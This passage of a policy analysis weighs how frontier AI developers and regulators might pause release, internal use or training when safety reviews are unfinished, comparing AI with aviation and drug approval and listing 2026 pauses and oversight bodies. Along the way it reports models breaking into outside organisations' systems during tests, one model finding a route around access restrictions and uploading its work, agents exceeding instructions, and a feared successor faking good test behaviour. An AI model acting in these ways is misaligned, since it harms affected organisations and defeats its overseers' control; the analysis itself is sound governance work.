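Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who do delegated work and assign them safety advisers. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees and must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before delegating safety findings on critical new features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the act found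 that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug reviewers mostly assess evidence that already exists. A company runs years of trials before it applies, and its application can reach 100,000 pages. If the FDA is short of staff, that evidence goes unread. An outside AI evaluator, however, often has to produce the evidence during the review. When Cedar's evaluator ran out of time, nobody had run the long practical tasks, so a larger team would still have had to run them before there were any results to read. Fees could pay for more AI evaluators, as they did for drug reviewers, but would not by themselves give those evaluators access to the model.

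AI models change much faster than drugs. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released its successor, Astra, in September. Under a ten-month target, a model's review could easily take longer than its time as the developer's best product. A drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, but developers can retrain a model and users can connect it to new tools, so approval of one fixed version would soon be out of date.

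Medical regulators save time by relying on earlier reviews. A generic drug maker can use the FDA's findings on the brand-name drug if it shows that its version has the same active ingredient and works the same way in the body. The maker of a new medical device can often avoid a full review by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2024 the FDA charged $21,760 for an equivalence review and $483,560 for a full one. AI has no equally reliable test of whether two models are equivalent, and the 737 MAX shows that a familiar design can draw attention away from a dangerous new feature.

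Researchers have been able to study rushed drug approvals because the FDA records when it approves each drug and what goes wrong later. AI developers rarely publish enough about their testing periods for similar studies of AI releases. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, recommends putting several supporting measures in place before such a system applies to these models. Records of AI review dates and later incidents would be a useful addition because they could show whether short reviews let dangerous models through.

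Delegation is the closest match to current AI practice, because developers already do much of their own testing. But the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft and can take back delegated work, while a private AI evaluator usually can do neither. Delegation also needs reviewers outside the company who know enough about a new model to decide which tests its developer should not run alone, and who are told when the developer makes the model more powerful during the review.

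## What is paused: general release, internal use or training

A frontier model can do harm before its general release. Its developer may already be using it to write software or help build its successor, and several unreleased models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A rule about unfinished safety reviews therefore has to specify which activity must stop. The developer can hold back general release, limit access to selected users, limit its own internal use of the model, or delay training.

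### What each pause prevents and leaves open

A pause on general release keeps the model from the public, including criminals who would have paid for access, so it protects against misuse even when nobody knows exactly what the model can do. If Cedar's developer held back release for the sixteen missing days of testing, no novice could ask Cedar for help with a pathogen during those days. But the developer's staff could still use Cedar, and a thief could still copy its weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk if the developer can't protect them.

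Giving selected users access first is a weaker restriction, but it lets defenders use a model with strong hacking abilities to fix their own systems before attackers get something similar. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026 because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model on the first day. If that is right, the restriction did not keep unapproved users out. Selected users are also a poor substitute for evaluators, since they use the model for their own work and may never try the tasks that would reveal a danger.

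Limiting internal deployment restricts what the model can do inside the company. Developers often use a model internally long before they sell it. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Internal models can also be more dangerous than the versions customers get. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that internal models may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions, such as permission to change the company's code and run commands on its systems.

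Limiting internal deployment does not remove the dangers of testing. A ban on everyday staff use, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during an evaluation. A developer cannot ban testing too, because the review would then never finish, so it has to make the tests safer, for instance by running them on computers with no route to the internet.

Delaying training prevents the most risk from a new model, because nobody can misuse, steal or lose control of a model that does not exist, but it does not reduce the risks from existing models. Its effect also depends on which stage of training the developer delays. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A developer that postpones pretraining can still make its current models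 more capable through reinforcement learning, and it can use the delay to improve the data and methods for the postponed run.

When reviewers are scarce, delaying training helps mainly with future models. If developers trained new models less often, fewer would join the review queue, which can shorten waits sharply, as in the earlier example. But Cedar has already finished training, and delaying its successor would not get Cedar's missing biological tests done unless the developer or the evaluator moved people onto them.

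### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks developers and regulators are focusing their safeguards on the wrong stage. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026. He argued that a smart model with goals its developers did not intend would already cause harm during training or internal tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Hobbhahn also worked on, called internal deployment a key source of the risks from frontier AI.

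To do damage, a model needs the ability, some tendency to use it, and a connection to something it could damage. It can have all three before any customer uses it. An AI agent in training or testing often runs code on real computers, and testers may have removed its safeguards to see what it can do.

There is now good evidence that models can cause harm before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' systems. Several of these cases happened during security tests. OpenAI has also described a model that spent an hour looking for a way around restrictions on outside access, found one, and uploaded its work to a public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

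The evidence for the other part of Hobbhahn's claim, that the models had goals of their own, is weaker. Some of them had been told to hack something and were connected to the internet by mistake. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for its case. An attack on a real company causes real harm even if the model mistakes the company for part of an exercise, but better test environments might be enough to prevent it. A model that deliberately looks for a way out is a harder problem, and OpenAI's example is closer to that.

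Internal use can also cause harm more slowly, by speeding up the development of the next model. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI help, WSOC-TV reported. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how a developer could use an untrustworthy model to build a more capable one that inherits its goals. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene. The successor might be able to fake good behaviour in tests or influence the decision about its own release.

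If a pause applied only to general release, a developer that missed the deadline for a safety review would have to keep the model off the market but could still use it to write code and design its successor. Current law has much the same weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that American and European rules in 2025 focused mainly on systems that outside users could reach, and that their scope was ambiguous enough for some internal systems to escape oversight.

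If Hobbhahn is right, the rule needs at least two earlier checkpoints. Somebody should check that the environment will contain the model before any training run or test in which it can act on real systems, and check the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring before internal deployment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes risk assessments among five principles for new legislation. Under this proposal, companies would assess security, monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Regulators could block training, internal deployment or commercial release, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

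But Hobbhahn's statement goes too far if it means that release hardly matters. METR, which also wants earlier testing, agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms. Suppose Cedar can help a novice make a biological weapon but has no tendency to misbehave. It may be fairly safe when only a few thousand vetted employees can use it, but very dangerous when a hundred million customers can. The gate before general release matters most for this risk, though earlier gates matter more for a model that might attack something on its own.

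#### When holding back release makes things worse

AI Futures Notes goes further than Hobbhahn and argues that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps getting more powerful models while the public has less idea of what AI can do, outside researchers can't study the best models, and a few people control abilities that nobody else has. For models nearly able to automate AI research, it argues that companies should reverse the usual order and release them publicly before using them for that research.

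The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that publishing a model helps rival developers catch up, which is plausibly the biggest drawback of release. The author is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good.

One of the post's examples is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. Four months later, the post tentatively argued that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because the risk of a global catastrophe seemed low. That may have been a fair judgement about a model that many people had examined, but it is harder to apply to a model whose review is unfinished, because the missing tests were supposed to establish whether the risk was low. The argument therefore supports pausing internal use along with release better than it supports releasing an unreviewed model.

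### Waiting for a fixed number of days

Some proposals make the developer wait for a set time, whether or not a review is finished. In November 2026 Anna Wang proposed a waiting period for internal use. When a developer saves a checkpoint, it would calculate the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to an auditor. The developer could not use the checkpoint internally until a set number of days after the filing. Wang would start with 10 days and perhaps raise the number to 90, with an exception for emergencies.

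Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may lengthen this period later. During the wait, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The rule does not bar uses unrelated to AI research, such as work on the company's billing software.

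Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can contribute to research on its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

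One advantage of a calendar rule is that anyone can check whether 14 days have passed, whereas developers and evaluators can argue for weeks over whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators would also know in advance when they could work, and the developer would gain nothing from choosing easy tests, since no result would shorten the wait. Unlike a rule that requires proof of danger, a calendar rule would also apply to a model that nobody had tested.

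The start of the period has to be as clear as its length. Wang's filing date is clear, but "after training" is less so, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run, and Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier. Changes to the model cause problems under Wang's rule too. If a developer repairs a flaw on the ninth day, the repaired file has a different fingerprint. Restarting the ten days would give the developer a reason to leave small flaws unrepaired, but not restarting them could let staff begin using a version that is only one day old. The rule would need a list of minor repairs that do not restart the wait. Even with that list, the fingerprint could not show that nobody had used the model early.

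#### How much delay the waiting periods would cause

Critics of Amodei's proposal mostly object that the waits are too short to slow AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested these waits using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

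Both delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new generation of models. They are still fairly short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had a similarly low opinion of the 14-day rule. He assumed that six more generations would be needed once AI began improving itself. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

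In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not gain that much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that even two years would be too little, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. These figures depend on forecasts that nobody can check yet, and the 126 days come from a single model. But the delay is short because a ban on using one new system causes much less delay than a ban on using AI for research, and this reason does not depend on the model's exact numbers.

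#### Why time alone does not supply reviewers

A wait that barely slows AI progress could still be long enough for a safety review. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period contains ten working days, half of the 20 in the EU's code of practice. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR's active work on GPT-5 in 2025 lasted three weeks, a week longer than Anthropic's waiting period. If Wang's first 10 days are calendar days, they contain six to eight working days. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, which is ample if the reviewers can start on the first day.

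Review teams often can't finish before a waiting period ends. In the earlier queue, with three teams and 30 models a year, 82% of reviews would be unfinished after 14 days, 37% after 60 days and 21% after 90. A fourth team would cut the 60-day figure to 16%, so hiring one would leave slightly fewer reviews unfinished than extending the wait from 60 to 90 days. If no team is qualified to review a particular risk, every review of that risk would be unfinished however long the wait.

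These calculations are probably optimistic about internal use, because developers save many more checkpoints than they release. If every checkpoint needed a full review before staff could use it, the queue would be far longer. A practical rule would reserve full reviews for checkpoints much more capable than the last one reviewed.

A fixed wait also ends on the same day whether or not anyone has used it to examine the model. If the review is unfinished by then, the wait amounts to releasing at a deadline, only earlier in development. Amodei is more enthusiastic about a different kind of pause, which would stop training or deployment until the developer had matching safeguards. He likes the incentive it creates, because a developer can shorten the pause by making its technology safer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

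A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait, starting when evaluators have everything in the test plan, and allowing internal use only once the minimum has passed and the evaluators have finished. It could use some of the wait for work it has to do anyway, such as tightening security. Anthropic did something like this with its November training delay, when it moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Those employees may improve the company's own testing, but they don't add to the supply of independent evaluators because they work for Anthropic.

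### What developers paused in 2026

The table below covers voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out the US government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Activity stopped | Stated reason | Length | What ended it, or must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview, with access for selected users | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | About four months, counted from February | Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June; later Mythos models stayed restricted |
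| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face | Weeks; many activities were still on hold on 18 August | Secure systems had to be ready |
| August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability | Varied by activity | The work had to meet the new rules |
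| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models planned for release, and its largest planned training run | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Progress on OpenAI's own security work |
| August | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Improving alignment and security | Several weeks for the training environments | End not confirmed |
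| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions | Open-ended | OpenAI must be confident in additional safeguards; end not confirmed |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model fell short of OpenAI's standard on unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | End not confirmed |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Further testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Not disclosed | Amodei described it in the past tense; end not confirmed |
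| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | Open-ended | Classifiers must improve; still in force on 30 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress; still in force on 30 November |

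People often confuse the last two rows. The pause on general release covers models that Anthropic has already trained, and it has no end date. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for models that capable. The pretraining delay moved the start of training for a future model from November to January so that Anthropic could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay.

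Some news coverage confused the release pause with the training delay, though Scripps News distinguished them. Johnson's article describes the release pause as lasting six weeks, which is the length of the training delay. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions release, but the article describes a delay in training. Anyone who relied on either article might expect Anthropic to resume general releases in January, which it has not promised.

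Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so the company decided on that delay well before Amodei's essay. It then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause on general release began after that date or it covers only more capable models. Amodei's wording, that Anthropic "recently paused" the release of new frontier models, is consistent with both.

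*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's August pause of external hacking evaluations and some training. Stopping an unsafe test is sensible, but the safety review gets no results from that test until it resumes. If the developer still releases the model on the original date, the pause has made the review worse.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a model that failed its review. It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised actions. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the decision but said the published information did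 not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The developers paused because a model had done something alarming, because they could not rule out a dangerous ability, or because their own safeguards were not good enough. None of them gave a lack of outside review as the reason. The closest case is Anthropic's limit on internal deployment, which gave it time for more testing, but Amodei described testing by Anthropic itself and did not mention waiting for an outside evaluator. OpenAI planned outside tests of Astra during its August restrictions, but did not say that it had imposed the restrictions because those tests were missing.

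Companies may have had reasons they did not state, and a company might rather announce that it is raising its standards than say it could not find an evaluator. Still, the pattern matches the companies' safety frameworks, none of which treats a lack of outside review alone as a reason to wait. Judging by this record, Cedar's developer would probably not have paused, because the four days of testing that did take place had found nothing wrong.

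## Who decides, and how independent they are

Cedar's biology evaluator knows that sixteen days of testing are missing but can't stop the release. Cedar's chief executive can, but doing so would lose the company sales. Most current arrangements have the same problem. The people best placed to notice an inadequate review rarely have the authority to delay a release, and those with the authority either work for the developer or see little of the developer's work.

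The table compares the main candidates for that authority as they stood at the end of November 2026, or as their supporters propose them.

| Who could decide | Access | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Power to stop a release | Speed | Accountability and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and safety committees | Full | High | Low | Full | Hours | Answer to the board; outsiders cannot appeal |
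| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High, but few people | Depends on who pays and on the terms | None | Warnings in days, full findings in weeks | Published findings; no formal appeal |
| Licensed private auditors (proposed) | Set by law or contract | Varies | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | None, but they can alert the government | Weeks | Could lose their licence |
| Industry standards body (proposed) | Set by its rules | High | Moderate at best | Weak unless a law supports it | Weeks | Depends on its design |
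| Government testing centre | Voluntary in the US | High in security fields | High, but exposed to politics | None in the US today | Weeks | Answers to the government and legislature |
| Regulator or court | Can be compelled by law | Relies on testers | High | Full, if a law grants it | Days for a temporary order, months for a full case | Published reasons and appeals |

### Company leaders and safety committees

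At present, the developer usually decides both whether its review was good enough and whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gained a more specific power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's reorganisation. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It could therefore hold a model back just because testing was unfinished, without proof of danger, but it has no duty to do so.

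Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) identifies Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as the current officer. McCandlish says he also leads much of Anthropic's safety work, so he may have to judge work that he oversees. The board can replace a chief executive who ignores it, but that power is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for the following week.

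Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 edition of its framework named three that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The later version requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework gives the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no special power over releases.

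Company leaders can see everything and act within hours. But they bear the cost of a delay, and nobody outside the company can appeal a decision to release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) credits Anthropic with trying to be responsible when it withheld Mythos Preview, but objects that the public was relying on a few executives' discretion.

A stock market listing gives more people a financial interest in the launch date. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. According to WSOC-TV, they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. This suggests that investors don't always react badly to pauses, though one day's trading doesn't show that they welcome them.

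### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators reduce the company's information advantage, but the company still makes the decision. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team continuing access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the team's tasks as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

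Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and that SecureBio was also an evaluator.

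These organisations' rights vary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR was in the highest tier, so Accenture had not yet reached it, although Anthropic had announced Accenture as an embedded evaluator a month earlier.

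METR's six researchers have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they cannot ordinarily see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

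An evaluator's right to publish matters a great deal when a review is unfinished. The public knows that SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra because SecureBio disclosed it. If Cedar's evaluator needed the developer's permission to publish, the developer could keep outsiders from learning that the long practical tasks were missing.

#### What METR could examine

METR had already spent two months inside Anthropic on a separate project, which led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That project offers the best public evidence of what deep access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal figures on test scores, training compute,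 headcount and the use of AI, and saw results for unreleased models.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate helps show how soon stronger safeguards may be needed, but not whether any particular model was ready for release.

Access also let METR challenge Anthropic's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated how much research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development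 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings showed Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made checking harder, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have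 to trust METR.

#### Whether the access matches the promise

thezvi argues that the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived contact with reality, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect. The redacted November report is weak evidence for this, because McCandlish says the project began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. The terms of the scheme are better evidence. Even METR ordinarily can't see how the models are designed, and SecureBio needs permission to publish. OpenAI's arrangement falls further short of Altman's pledge if its assessors can't read internal messages, as one researcher reported.

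Some critics also doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades.

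The November project supports his concern, because it took about 27 person-weeks to investigate a few questions at one company. Six people, each working 46 weeks, could complete about ten such projects in a year if they did nothing else. That might be enough to check whether the company has given other evaluators the time and access their test plans require, but not to repeat all the tests.

#### Evaluators who depend on the developer

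METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses free access to their models. It acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that this encourages a "cordial relationship" with them. Its staff work in the same research centre as some AI company employees, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

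Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would be impractical. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths. A workable rule would ban evaluators from owning shares in the developer or doing other significant business with it, and require them to disclose personal ties. METR could probably meet this standard, while Accenture would have to give up either its sales partnership or its role as an evaluator.

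Such a rule would not stop a developer from withdrawing access after a critical report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. A developer could then replace its evaluator only with one that met the same conditions.

Even a fully independent evaluator would lack the power to stop a release. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This is a little too broad, because the tester, Apollo, was commenting only on its own tests of deception and sabotage, not on every risk. But Apollo's warning did not require OpenAI to wait for better evidence.

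Publicity gives evaluators some influence. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them. The criticism improved the company's argument, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

### Licensed auditors and an industry body

A government could license private companies to audit developers and give these auditors legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced such a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), explains that an auditor, called an independent verification organisation, would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce if it found that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict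 the model, even during development.

This procedure depends on evidence of danger. Cedar's auditor would have found no imminent risk to report. Sexton notes that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill.

Under the bill, developers would pay their auditors, and Sexton warns that a badly designed scheme could produce rubber stamps. Letting developers choose their auditors makes this worse, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five qualified auditors each have an independent 80% chance of declaring a particular review inadequate. An auditor assigned at random would have a 20% chance of approving the review. If the developer could find out each auditor's view before hiring one, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding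 at least one who would approve it.

Developers wouldn't usually know an auditor's view precisely, but they could learn a lot from its earlier reports and choose a lenient one. The government could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and revoking the licences of auditors that repeatedly approve inadequate reviews. It could also require a developer that dismisses an auditor to publish the auditor's unfinished findings.

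In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment. Developers would contribute expertise that a government might struggle to hire, and the body could update its tests without waiting for new legislation.

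FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money mainly from them. It can fine or expel its members, who can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. But it has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked a decision by such a body could leave it and release its model.

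The founding companies might also write rules that suit themselves. They could choose a standard they all already meet, or one that only a rich company could afford. A majority of outside directors and a government regulator with power to overrule the body would reduce both risks. FINRA already works under that kind of government supervision.

Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models. Rival developers have the expertise, but they would gain from delaying a competitor and could learn its secrets during the tests. They might also go easy on each other in return for the same treatment. Their findings could be useful evidence, but a developer's rivals should not have the final say on its releases.

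Someone has to ensure that companies act on test results, whoever does the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities.

### What present law allows

No American or European law requires developers to wait for a completed outside review before general release. Some authorities can punish a developer or restrict its model after a violation, and the US government has found another way to stop a model.

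| Measure | Status at the end of November 2026 | Can anyone stop a release because the review was not done? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No |
| US export controls | In force | Perhaps; the government used them to suspend Claude Fable 5, but no rule covers missing review |
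| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Perhaps; it can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve launches |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No; the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No; the state will be able to seek penalties |
| Illinois's framework | Modelled on California's approach | Apparently not |

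Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency a large role but no veto. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes independent assessments by research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work under government contracts and do not depend on developers' money. Their reviews would help catch technical errors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would not add a power to stop a release.

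The White House Accord of 29 September is weaker still. Its signatories promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator and to monitor whether their models follow human intentions. A company that broke the pledge might be embarrassed, but nobody could use the accord to hold back its model.

The government can nevertheless stop a model when it wants to. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it issued an export control directive that, in Sexton's account, effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. It might also suspend an unreviewed model, but the developer could not know in advance what would lead the government to impose or lift the suspension.

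The European Commission's power has a clearer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate" and does not expressly require proof that the model is dangerous. A developer that skipped a required evaluation could therefore face a restriction, but it could argue that the restriction was disproportionate, especially if the missing tests concerned a minor risk. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. However, it does not approve models before launch, so people may already be using the model when the Commission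 acts.

California's law relies mainly on the developer's own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer promised twenty days of outside biological testing and provided four, but the short review might break no rule if the developer had never made that promise. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers can therefore keep their stronger commitments out of the document the state enforces.

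The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act went further and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version removed the ban. Even the original might not have covered Cedar, because someone would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. If Congress agreed, a state could still adopt stricter limits on releases.

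### Giving a public authority the last word

In his November essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also suggests that CAISSI could decide when to impose the pause he favours for models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. CAISSI already tests models and has access to classified information, so it is a reasonable choice to make the technical judgement. But the proposal would cover Cedar only if the law treated an untested capability as one the model might have.

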